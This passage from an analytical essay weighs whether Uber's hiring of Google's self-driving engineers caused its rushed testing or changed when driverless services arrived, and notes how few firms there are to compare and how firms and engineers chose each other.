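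It is less clear that poaching caused the haste. Before he hired anyone, Travis Kalanick thought second place would be fatal, and Levandowski texted him in 2016 that it was a race they needed to win, Jeong reported. That belief explains both the hiring and the rush to test. If Uber had trained its own engineers, it might have been just as reckless, only later. Still, paying so much for a team creates pressure for quick results, and managers with very high salaries had a strong reason to keep the project looking successful.

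These delays mostly affected Uber. According to Business Insider, Waymo and GM never stopped their road tests after the Tempe crash, so the crash probably didn't change the date of the first public driverless service by much. Poaching could have delayed that date only by slowing Google down. Google's leaders had to spend time replacing people and fighting a lawsuit, and Waymo might have been ready in 2019 if everyone had stayed. But some of the people who left had been unhappy, and if they had stayed, Waymo might have spent longer arguing about strategy.

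### Why so few companies cannot settle the question

Of the eight companies compared, including Uber, only Waymo runs a driverless passenger service in more than a dozen American cities. Waymo had the earliest start, the richest parent company and the most driving data, and it kept many of its early engineers. Any of these could explain its lead, but with only one clear winner, there is no way to separate their effects.

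The companies and engineers also chose each other. Uber hired aggressively because it was far behind, so the link between heavy poaching and late results partly reflects late starters poaching more. Conversely, the best engineers may have joined companies that already looked likely to succeed, so a company with many veterans could do well even if they added little. Studies of inventors avoided this problem by measuring the effects of changes in the law or colleagues' deaths, but nobody has found a similar event to study for self-driving cars.

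Other companies also competed for engineers. Apple recruited them from carmakers, lost hundreds of them in 2016 and cancelled its car in 2024 without launching anything. Adding Apple to the table would make poaching look less effective. Adding the Chinese companies might have the opposite effect, since several of them run driverless services and some of their founders had left Baidu. The answer also depends on the year in which the comparison ends. Hiring a whole team looked like a very good idea in the autumn of 2016, when Uber was carrying passengers in Pittsburgh and Google had just lost Urmson.
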